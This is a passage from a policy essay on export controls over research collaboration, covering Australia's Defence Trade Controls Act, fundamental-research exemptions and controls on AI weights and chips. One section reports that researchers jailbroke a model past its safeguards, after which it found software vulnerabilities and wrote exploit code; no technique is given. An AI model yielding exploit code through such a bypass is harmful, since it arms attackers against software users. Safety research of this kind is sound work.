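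Section 10C concerns help with military items, including training, design and testing. An Australian engineer on sabbatical in Delhi would need a permit to help an Indian team test a military truck. The same help to a Canadian team in Ottawa would usually not need one, because the section exempts the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). It also exempts routine maintenance of lawfully supplied equipment, and work the government has already authorised under a separate law on people who train or work for foreign militaries. The section is likely to affect few academics outside defence engineering.

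### Who can do without a permit

The first large exemption, the AUKUS licence-free environment, covers supplies to citizens, permanent residents, companies and governments of Australia, Britain and the United States, as long as the recipient is in one of those three countries. The supplier must register with DEC and, before sending technology out of Australia, tell DEC what it is sending, to whom, where and when.

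The second is the Foreign Country List, which the Act already used for its brokering rules. Under section 10A, a registered supplier may share listed technology inside Australia with citizens and permanent residents of the countries on it. The current list, in the Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls (Foreign Country) Instrument 2024* (2024), has 31 countries, including 21 of the 27 members of the European Union, together with Britain, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and Argentina. China, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and all African countries are not on it. A person with two citizenships needs only one from the list, so a student with Brazilian and Italian passports qualifies.

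Some smaller exceptions depend on the recipient's job. One covers people with a security clearance from any Five Eyes government at roughly the level needed for secret information. Another lets a manufacturer receive what it needs to make a component, provided this does not reveal how to build the whole product. The Explanatory Statement gives the example of a researcher who has designed a vehicle for removing improvised bombs and sends a tyre company the blueprints for the vehicle's tyres.

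The exemptions for AUKUS, the listed countries and security clearances do not apply to technology on a separate list of excluded items. The Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls (Excluded DSGL goods and DSGL technology) Determination 2024* has 57 entries, and 53 of them cover only Part 1 items, such as landmines, nerve agents, naval nuclear propulsion and long-range missiles. The dual-use entries cover two chemicals used to make nerve agents, the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, equipment for intercepting phone calls, and classified spacecraft. A microbiologist in Melbourne would therefore need a permit to give listed technology for producing ricin to a visiting American, unless the research was exempt. Several entries name American engines, and one covers equipment whose development the US Department of Defense funds, so the list probably reflects American concerns as much as Australian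 ones.

### One laboratory, five nationalities

Suppose an Australian laboratory and a local company are building navigation software for underwater vehicles. The software falls under an entry in Part 2, and the company can veto publication. Assume the veto takes the project outside the exemption for fundamental research, which now covers applied as well as basic work meant for open publication. The team has members from Australia, Japan, India, the United States and China, and none of the four foreign members has Australian permanent residence.

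The supplier of the software needs the permit, not the recipient. The supplier is usually the university, which should first check the excluded list. That list has no dual-use entries for navigation or marine technology, so the exemptions are available. If the university has registered with DEC, it can share the code in the laboratory with its Japanese and Indian members, because both countries are on the Foreign Country List, and with its American member, who qualifies under both that list and AUKUS. The Australian is not a foreign person. The university therefore needs a permit only for the Chinese member. If it has not registered, it needs permits for all four foreign members.

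If the university emails the code to a member who is visiting Tokyo, the older offence of sending technology abroad, in section 10, applies instead. Its exception for employees covers Australians and citizens of the favoured countries, but only in the course of their work, and students have no such exception.

| Member | Receives the code in the Australian laboratory | Receives it by email in Tokyo, as an employee | Receives it by email in Tokyo, as a student |
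|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | No permit | No permit | Permit |
| Japanese | No permit | No permit | Permit |
| Indian | No permit | No permit | Permit |
| American | No permit | No permit | Permit |
| Chinese | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The university needs a permit even for the Australian student when that student is in Tokyo, because the AUKUS exemption covers only recipients in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A laboratory head who remembers only that "China needs a permit" would miss this requirement.

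A change in the project can matter as much as a change of place. If the team adds software for a military sonar array that tracks submarines, that part of the work may fall under the excluded list. The university would then need a permit to share it with any of the four foreign members, including the American.

The department's guidance supports the main result. It gives the example of an international team in Australia working on a commercial hypersonic vehicle and planning to publish the outer shape but not the internal design. Members from favoured countries can collaborate freely if the technology is not excluded. The others need permits for anything outside the research exemption. One permit application can cover several people and a whole project, so the university in the navigation example would not have to apply each time a colleague shared a file with the Chinese member.

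### Too strict or not strict enough

The science academies and the universities considered the final law better than the government's first proposal, with reason. In December 2023 Tesch and Samuel still described a wider research definition as a matter for further consultation, but by March 2024 it was in the bill that Parliament passed. Drafters also seem to have narrowed the Act late. In section 10B, the paragraph that limits the offence to military and sensitive items is lettered (aa) and sits between (a) and (b), which usually means it was inserted after the others were lettered.

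The research sector's position had also changed since 2018. In its submission to the 2023 review, the Australian Academy of Science wrote that competition between nations was making people more aware of the security implications of international collaboration. The department also consulted more seriously than it had in 2011. It set up a working group with the research sector, and its briefings on the draft regulations in May 2024 reached more than 1,000 organisations, though only 23 sent written comments. Parliament had already passed the Act by then, so consultation on the regulations could change the conditions of the exemptions but not the offences.

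Greens senator David Shoebridge (not the Michael Shoebridge who wrote to Thom's review) objected that the law would put up a wall between Australia and most of world science. Most countries are indeed not on the country list, but he greatly overstated the effect on science. The restrictions cover only listed technology that falls outside the research exemption, and the steering group had found little of that technology in Australian publications. Nobody has made a similar check of unpublished work with companies, where section 10A applies most often. A student from Jakarta who wants to join such a project may find that the university prefers an applicant who needs no permit.

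Walker-Munro made nearly the opposite complaint, that the government had concentrated on aligning its laws with the American ones and had missed a chance to make advanced research safe and secure. The official reasons for the amendments give this some support, because they are mostly about faster defence trade. But the reform was not only about trade, since section 10A closed the gap inside Australia that Thom had considered real. The section does little to help a university judge the risks of a particular partner, because citizenship is a crude guide. A Japanese researcher with undisclosed ties to a hostile intelligence service needs no permit, while a Kenyan student with no such ties does. The new offences also do not cover unlisted work, including most general AI research, whoever receives it.

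### Since the penalties began

The exemptions have become established since March 2025. *Defense trade with Australia and UK further liberalized*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the US State Department issued its final rule on licence-free defence trade with Australia and Britain on 30 December 2025. In February 2026 DEC stopped accepting applications for one type of general licence for low-risk exports. Australian Defence Magazine's *DEC retires Australian General Licence* reports that use of the licence had fallen rapidly over five years, partly because of the amendments.

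The Foreign Country List and the excluded list of 2024 were still in use in April 2026. That month, in *The DSGL*, de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan (2026) briefed exporters for DEC on planned changes to the control list. The proposals include new Australian controls on quantum computing components, chip-making equipment, and integrated circuits and graphics processors with AI applications. Because these controls would not come from the international regimes, Australia can adopt them without waiting for consensus. Section 10A covers the whole of Part 2, so any technology the government adds to that part also becomes controlled inside Australian laboratories, without another vote on the offence.

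At the April briefing, someone asked whether a university would need a permit because it owned the chip-making instruments shown on one of the slides. The reply, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2026), was that each case depends on the activity, the item and any exemptions. Owning an instrument is not a supply of technology, so ownership alone should not trigger section 10A, but teaching a foreign student the listed technology behind it could.

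The department expects the new list to take effect between about April and October 2027. The government also promised to review the amendments after three years, which would also be in 2027. That promise is not in the Act, which keeps its five-year limit, and by late 2026 there was little public sign of preparation for the review. If it starts on time, reviewers will have to assess section 10A while the list that determines its reach is changing.

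## Writing the exemption for open research

The navigation software example rests on the assumption that a company's veto over publication takes a project outside the research exemption. That depends on how the country words the exemption and how officials interpret it. The wording matters to universities because exempt research needs no permit, whoever receives it.

Drafters have exempted research either because it has no practical aim or because the researchers intend to publish the results. Britain and the European Union use the first test, the United States uses the second, and Australia switched from the first to the second in September 2024.

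### The American directive of 1985

The publication test comes from a Cold War dispute over how much the Soviet bloc was learning from American universities. In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

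In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The results of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work, and the funding agency had to decide whether to do so before it awarded the grant.

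Physicists had fought for the policy, and the editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed it as the end of a debate dating back to a 1976 Defense Science Board report. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls rest on statutes. It also covers only federally funded research. In practice, open research is free of export controls only as far as the export rules themselves exempt it.

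### What each text exempts

The US rule on dual-use items exempts technology and software that come out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines fundamental research as research whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security ...". A sponsor may still check a manuscript for its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent.

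A companion rule treats a manuscript as published once the author sends it to a foreign co-author, a journal or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal accepts the work. The exemption covers the results of research but not the controlled technology used to produce them, so a laboratory that uses a controlled fabrication process in an open experiment may still need a licence to teach that process to a foreign student.

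The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on military items, have a narrower exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022) counts fundamental research as public information only if it is done at accredited universities in the United States. People disagree about whether results that are not yet public are exempt. AUECO, an association of university export control officers, described a common reading under which ITAR does not cover research results at all. Thom cited a State Department official's advice that only the published part is free from control. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may stay controlled until a government agency approves their release.

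Australia's old exemption covered "basic scientific research", meaning work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The export control regimes had agreed on this wording, and most of their members, including Britain, adopted it. The European Union's dual-use list uses it too. Under this definition, a secret theoretical study qualifies, but a published study on improving a radar does not.

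Information in the public domain has a separate exemption, but an author may need to share work before it is published. WorldECR's *Updated UK guidance* (2024) reports that British officials require a licence for controlled research sent abroad for peer review, because it is not yet public. An engineer in London therefore needs a licence to submit a paper on a listed dual-use sensor to a journal in Boston, while an engineer in Boston can submit the same paper to a journal in London without one.

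Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act now exempts technology from basic or applied research if the results are "intended for public disclosure, or would ordinarily be published or shared broadly". The results must also be free of any restriction on disclosure, "however imposed", that serves the security or defence of Australia or a foreign country. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fundamental Research and Nationality Deep Dive* (2024) advises researchers to use the OECD's definitions of basic and applied research. The OECD treats experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new products, as a separate category. This could matter in AI, where building a working system from known methods may look more like development than research.

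The Australian exemption is also narrower than the American one in that it covers technology but not software. Software that is already public is exempt under the public domain rule. But an Australian group that plans to release a listed program next year may need a permit to share it with a Chinese student now, while a group in the United States would not.

### Four AI projects under each text

Suppose that four university groups work on AI for steering drones, and that each produces something on the relevant control list. Most general AI research produces nothing on such a list, so it needs no exemption.

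One group publishes a new training method. Another trains a model with money from a company that can veto publication. A third is funded by a defence ministry that limits who may see the results. A fourth publishes a paper about its model but withholds the weights.

| Project | Basic scientific research (Australia until 2024, Britain, EU) | Australia since September 2024 | US dual-use rule | US military rules (ITAR) |
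|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | Controlled until public, because it has a practical aim | Exempt | Exempt, including drafts | Exempt once public, disputed before |
| Company-funded model with a veto | Controlled, because of its aim | Uncertain | Controlled | Controlled |
| Defence-funded project with access limits | Controlled, unless the work is purely theoretical | Controlled | Controlled while the limits last | Controlled |
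| Paper with the weights held back | Weights controlled | Paper exempt, weights uncertain | Paper exempt, weights controlled | Paper exempt once public, weights controlled |

The published method easily passes both publication tests. It fails the test of aims because better steering is a practical aim. In 2015, Australia softened the effect of that test for dual-use work by exempting supplies made in preparation for publication.

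The company's veto ends the exemption under both American rules. Under the Australian definition it is a commercial restriction, so it does not break the condition about security. It is still unclear whether results count as "intended for public disclosure" if a company can stop their release. The Australian Department of Defence gives the example of a laboratory that develops a military radar with a defence contractor and needs the contractor's approval to publish. It concludes that the work does not qualify. The contractor's reasons for refusing might be commercial or military, so the example does not settle the case of a car maker. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act*, a law firm's guide, advises partners to be ready to apply for a permit if parts of the research must stay unpublished, and a careful university would do so.

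Australia's reform made the exemption stricter for defence-funded work. Under the old wording, a theoretical study of how neural networks learn stayed exempt even if a defence ministry restricted the results to approved readers. That restriction now disqualifies it. In the United States, research that loses the exemption because of government security conditions regains it once the researchers have met those conditions and are free to publish. A general reminder of export laws in the grant does not count as such a condition.

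Australia's exemption may cover model weights that authors hold back for commercial reasons but not weights they hold back for fear of military misuse. The exemption applies to technology "produced in the course of" qualifying research, and does not clearly require the authors to publish all of it. Authors with commercial reasons could therefore argue that their weights are an exempt by-product of an open project. Authors who fear military misuse have a weaker argument, because they have restricted disclosure for a purpose connected with security. Neither group is exempt if officials treat weights as software and not as technology. Under the American dual-use rule, anything the authors decide to keep restricted becomes subject to the regulations again, although they need a licence only if the item, recipient or use requires one.

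### Whether the old wording blocked real work

In 2018 universities told Thom that the test of aims put them at a disadvantage. They argued that researchers do the vast majority of their work, even theoretical work, with some application in mind, so an exemption for research without one covers little. The University of Adelaide warned its staff in *Defence Trade Controls Act (DTCA)* that the law might still affect applied work.

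Thom replied that the American exemption had many exceptions, and asked for cases where Australia had controlled an activity that the United States had not. The universities supplied one hypothetical case and no real ones. Thom decided they had not made a case for changing the definition.

This is fair evidence that the old wording seldom stopped anyone, because the universities had a strong incentive to produce an example. But the request could not uncover projects that researchers never started, or transfers by people who never looked at the control list. It also required somebody to show what American law would have allowed, and Thom had concluded that a direct comparison of the two systems was neither possible nor useful.

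Cryptographers came closest to meeting the request. Vanessa Teague described a technique for counting encrypted preferential votes without revealing any single ballot. It used longer encryption keys than the control list allows, so it needed a permit in Australia. Others said at Thom's roundtables that American colleagues needed no permit for such work. Thom could not verify that, but the American dual-use rule would probably have exempted the technique if the researchers meant to publish it.

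The government changed the definition in 2024 even though no better example had appeared. By then the stakes were higher, because section 10A would extend the controls to teaching inside Australian laboratories. The Australian Academy of Science and ATSE, the academy for technology and engineering, asked in their Senate submission for a definition compatible with the American one and written into the Act. The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2023 [Provisions]* (2024) records that the committee recommended putting a definition in the bill, "whatever that might be". The old definition was in the control list, which the minister can amend. In the Academy of Science's *Proposed changes to Defence Bill strike a better balance*, its president, Chennupati Jagadish, welcomed a definition that nobody could change "on a whim".

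### Why the most widely shared results are the least controlled

Under the Australian and American dual-use rules, the wider the audience researchers intend to reach, the fewer controls they face. Suppose that two laboratories discover the same way to help drones evade air defences, and that the method is listed as dual-use technology. The first laboratory posts it online for everybody and needs no permit. The second thinks the method too dangerous to post and wants to show it only to a trusted colleague from Kenya. It does need a permit, although the method is equally dangerous in both cases. For the same reason, a group may be free to release listed model weights to the whole world but need a permit to lend them to one foreign partner.

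A test based on the researcher's aims avoids this result, but those aims are also a poor guide to danger, as the department's complaint to Thom about hypersonic data illustrates.

One defence of the publication test is that openness is worth the risk. A 1985 White House directive argued that American science was strong because ideas moved freely, and that this strength was essential to security. Corson's finding supported that argument as it applied to universities in the early 1980s. But the directive also warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. Much AI research now involves such partnerships, so Corson's finding is weaker evidence for AI than for the physics and engineering of its time.

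Another defence of the exemption is that nobody can contain published work. This is a good reason not to require a permit for a paper that anyone can download, but a poor one for exempting a manuscript that exists on two laptops, which a government could still stop from spreading. Australian officials had used the same premise to argue for the publication offence of 2012. The case for exempting drafts has to rest on the burden of controlling them, since scientists exchange drafts constantly and the steering group's check suggests that few contain controlled technology.

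Defenders also point out that governments can still classify dangerous work. Classification is better targeted than an export permit, since it applies to a particular project and binds everyone who handles the results. But under the 1985 directive the funding agency decides whether to classify research before it begins, so classification works best when the danger is foreseeable. It does little about a surprising result or a project funded by a company or charity.

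Australia's minister can forbid the publication of listed technology, but this power may not fill the gap, because the Act no longer counts technology from fundamental research as listed. A government lawyer could reply that the minister's notice is a security restriction and so ends the exemption. That reasoning is circular, because the minister can issue the notice only if the technology is already listed, and the definition doesn't resolve the problem.

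Governments can instead name items that the exemption does not cover. Under the American dual-use rule, files that let a machine make a gun or its frame stay controlled even after somebody posts them online, as does some published encryption software. A government could treat the weights of a dangerous AI model the same way. This would mean judging danger again, but only for a few named items. In the United States, the government would then have to show that the control did not violate the constitutional protection of speech.

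### Encryption code and free speech

The main American precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish it. In the early 1990s the State Department told him that the program was a munition and needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal district court ruled against the government. In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed by two votes to one.

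The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, so the code in the case was protected speech. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, such as short deadlines and prompt judicial review, and the panel found that the encryption rules lacked them. It stressed that its decision was narrow and did not hold that all software is speech.

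The cryptographers who wrote to Thom cited this ruling as evidence that other democracies protect such work. They did not mention that the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn the opinion in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the appeal ended without a new decision on the constitutional question. Bernstein challenged the revised rules, but the district court dismissed that case in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it sent the case back without striking down the controls.

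American law therefore gives a researcher a serious argument against having to get a licence to publish source code, but not a settled right. The argument is weaker for model weights, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, whereas hardly anybody could learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A court might still protect the release of weights as part of scientific communication, particularly if the licensing office had no deadlines or clear criteria.

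Australian researchers have less protection because Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech, only an implied freedom of political communication. Publishing military technology is still an offence, but the offence does not cover research that meets the new definition.

### American pressure on the exemption

The American dual-use exemption still had its 2016 wording in August 2026. Politicians who consider it too generous have mostly used research funding to restrict collaborations, which they can do without changing what counts as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces this shift to a presidential memorandum of January 2021, which also led to new disclosure duties. Congress had already told the Pentagon to list foreign institutions linked to unwanted technology transfer. Universities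 call this the Section 1286 list, after the provision that created it.

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would stop federal money for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports national defence, among other institutions. It was still a bill in March 2026. The House also passed the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to its version of the annual defence act. The American Institute of Physics reported that university associations objected to the amendment's "enormously broad definitions", which they said would force institutions to end work with many foreign universities.

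Two other proposals concerned people who had worked on defence research. Congress did not enact the first, which would have made universities track certain researchers after they left. The other would have barred principal investigators from some foreign jobs. APLU and AAU, which represent American research universities, called that restriction unenforceable. The final defence act for fiscal 2026 extended a narrower existing limit, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. That limit restricts funding if an individual receives support from an institution on the Section 1286 list.

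On 8 July 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that researchers would no longer be able to use its money to work with organisations on the government's restricted-party lists. The full ban replaces case-by-case approval and also covers the organisations' employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agency intended to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began in October. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and wrote the SAFE Research Act, called on all federal agencies to do the same.

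Later in July, the Pentagon extended its research blacklist to Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's leading civilian universities, as Frontado (2026) reported in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*. An American AI researcher can still send Fudan an unpublished draft of open research without an export licence, but may lose Pentagon funding for working with colleagues there. Anyone at Fudan can read the finished paper, so the restriction at most prevents the help and shared practice that come with working together. It does not apply to researchers who take no federal money.

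These conditions could also affect the export exemption. The dual-use rule treats limits on which categories of people may take part in federally funded research as a specific national security control. The results stay exempt only if the researchers satisfy every such control and remain free to publish. If officials treat the new collaboration bans as controls of this kind, a university that broke one could lose the exemption as well as the grant. In October the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk their federal funding. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that institutions were cutting ties in response.

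## Deciding which AI research to control

An exemption for open research matters only when the research produces something a government controls, and most AI research in late 2026 does not.

### Where AI appears on the lists

The Wassenaar dual-use list and Part 2 of the DSGL mention AI only as hardware, in entries for neural network chips and "neural computers", machines whose circuits change the strength of their own connections in response to earlier data. Both entries date from the 1990s. Neither list has an entry for model weights, training software or machine learning as such. Australia's planned additions, including graphics processors with AI applications, are also mostly hardware.

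Export controls apply to AI research mainly through listed products. Code for steering a listed drone is one example. The list entries usually cover software "specially designed" for the product, or the technology required for it, so similar work with wider uses tends not to be covered.

| AI work | Entry that can cover it | Similar work that is probably outside |
|---|---|---|
| Steering an underwater vehicle | Uncrewed submersibles that choose a course without live human help | A route-planning method for warehouse robots |
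| Flying a drone | Software for operating drones that can fly out of sight for an hour or more | General code for learning by trial and error |
| Recognising ships by sound | Software that processes signals from towed underwater microphones in real time | Sorting old recordings of whales |
| Navigating without satellites | Software that brings a navigation system up to a listed accuracy | A better map application for phones |
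| Breaking into computers | Technology for developing "intrusion software" | Work to report a flaw to the software's maker |

A large language model might help with all five tasks, but it is not specially designed for any of them, so it probably falls outside every entry in the table. A catch-all control could still stop a particular transfer, but only if somebody knew or suspected what the recipient meant to do.

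### The American control on model weights

The United States tried to fill this gap in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the American dual-use list. The entry covered "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Parameters here are the model's weights, and operations are the calculations a computer performs during the main training run and any later training.

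The bureau chose weights because they are the hardest part of an advanced AI system to reproduce. Designs and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who obtains the weights can also easily copy them and can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. The bureau did not control access through applications and online interfaces, because the developer keeps the weights then.

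Officials could not directly measure how dangerous a model was, so they used the computing power used to train it as a proxy. Among models of the same design, those trained with more computing power generally perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they know then whether a model will exceed the threshold. The bureau did not control models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It acknowledged that a better measure might be found later.

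An exporter would have needed a licence to send the weights to any destination, with a presumption of refusal for most countries. Organisations based in the United States and 18 partners, including Australia, could have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also dropped the deemed export requirement for people employed by organisations based in those places. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher employed by an American university could therefore have worked with controlled weights without a licence, but a Chinese student who was not employed there could not.

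The control exempted published weights. It also exempted weights derived from a published model, unless the extra training was very large, and any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one. Because of this last exemption, each stronger open model could remove the control from closed American models of similar ability. This was sensible, because a thief gains little from weights no better than those on a public website, but it also meant that a foreign company could loosen an American control by releasing a model.

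The rule never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the text was still in the regulations. The department removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm summary. Nobody had to comply with the entry during its 22 months in the regulations, so there is no evidence of how well a control on weights would have worked.

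### How far a university cluster is from the threshold

Suppose that a university has 512 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. If one project uses the whole cluster for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is

512 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

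This is about 1/63 of 10²⁶, and the cluster would need more than 15 years to reach that number. Under the bureau's counting method, training a simple network takes six operations per weight for each item of data, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the same approximation holds for a language model, 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations would train 70 billion weights on about 3.8 trillion words and word fragments. A model that size would be substantial for research, but the rule would not have covered it.

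Some academic machines are much larger. Isambard-AI, the national research supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GPUs of roughly this speed. The table compares it with the 512-GPU cluster, again at 40 per cent, and adds a threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. It was not an export control, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

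| Threshold | Operations | 512 GPUs | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological models, 2023 order | 10²³ | 6 days | 13 hours |
| Extra training of a published model, 2025 rule | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 years | 4 months |
| Unpublished weights, 2025 rule | 10²⁶ | 15 years | 17 months |

No single group is likely to get all of Isambard-AI for 17 months, so universities could not realistically reach the main threshold. The middle row shows that they could also adapt open models and keep the results private. By contrast, a modest cluster could cross the biological threshold in a week.

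A university could come under the 2025 rule unexpectedly through distillation, a common technique in which researchers train a small model on text that a stronger model has written. If one model had generated unpublished data that accounted for more than a tenth of the training operations, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

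A team in Ohio might have used 10²² operations to train a small model on private data from a company's closed model, which itself took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The team's model would then formally have been over the threshold, unless the exclusion for models behind the open frontier applied. The team could have avoided this by publishing its data or its weights. Otherwise it would have needed to know how much computing the company had used, which companies often keep secret.

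### The order against two models

The June 2026 order named specific products and set no threshold. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the company received a letter, which a US official confirmed came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

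Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an export control directive to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, including American researchers, because the order applied immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

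The order was stricter than the January 2025 rule, which left online access unrestricted and exempted employees. It may also have been stricter than ordinary deemed export law, which exempts permanent residents. Anthropic's description of the order includes no such exception.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

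Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models it had tested, including one with openly available weights. The government's public explanation was much less detailed. According to the email company Paubox, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the department and Anthropic had "worked closely" for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". This explanation gave other developers no criterion for judging their own models.

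On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

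In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody argued that governments can control chips because they are physical objects from a few manufacturers, but a trained model is a file that can be sent across the world in seconds. This is a good argument about weights that have leaked or that the developer has released, but it does not fit the June case, in which Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and cut off its customers within about a day.

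The order failed for other reasons. It depended on nationality, which the company could not check, and it left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available, although that model could do the same work. Cody also makes the second point, which is the stronger one because stopping one supplier achieves little when customers can go to another.

### Renting the chips

A developer who cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in another country. In November 2026 the United States tried to prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the measure as a way to stop data centres in third countries from getting around existing shipment restrictions.

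Anyone who exports or passes on the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This covers data centres anywhere in the world, as Morrison Foerster explains. Data centres already serving such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A GPU performing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The November rule therefore covers much smaller computing projects than the January 2025 rule was meant to cover.

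The 512-GPU university cluster stays below the limit even if it rents out every chip. A university with several thousand GPUs could exceed it by renting a large share to a Chinese company. An account for a visiting Chinese student should not count, because the rule covers computing power provided to or for companies. Whether a joint project with a Chinese university counts could depend on whether a company is also involved.

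Universities in some countries are affected more directly, as buyers. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Lutnick had determined that these countries carried a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The exception for American-owned customers does not help public universities in these countries.

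Computing power is easier to define and detect than anything else in AI export control. Chips have measurable speeds, and data centre operators keep customer records and can end access. Identifying who owns a customer is harder. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already made some chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening remote users. The November limit counts data centres together only if they are linked to work as one, so a customer could stay under it by renting 500 GPUs from each of three unconnected providers, though training a single large model across them would be hard.

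### Code, data, methods, test results and people

Weights and chips are relatively easy to name in a rule, and the most dangerous ones are mostly held by companies. Universities hold more of the other inputs to AI research.

**Training code** is easy to define, but most academic code is a variation on public software, and researchers often post it with their papers. The bureau chose not to control code in 2025 because anyone who has it still needs the chips, and that reason applies here too. A program that automates a particular weapons task could be worth controlling, but that decision would depend on the task.

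**Data** varies much more in how easily a government could control it. A government could hardly control text that anyone can copy from the web, but a laboratory's unpublished measurements of what makes a toxin more potent would be easy to describe, and a university may be the only place that has them. Developers have sometimes voluntarily left hazardous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and university partners released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Controls on data work only until somebody shares a copy, which regulators would struggle to detect because biologists constantly exchange data files.

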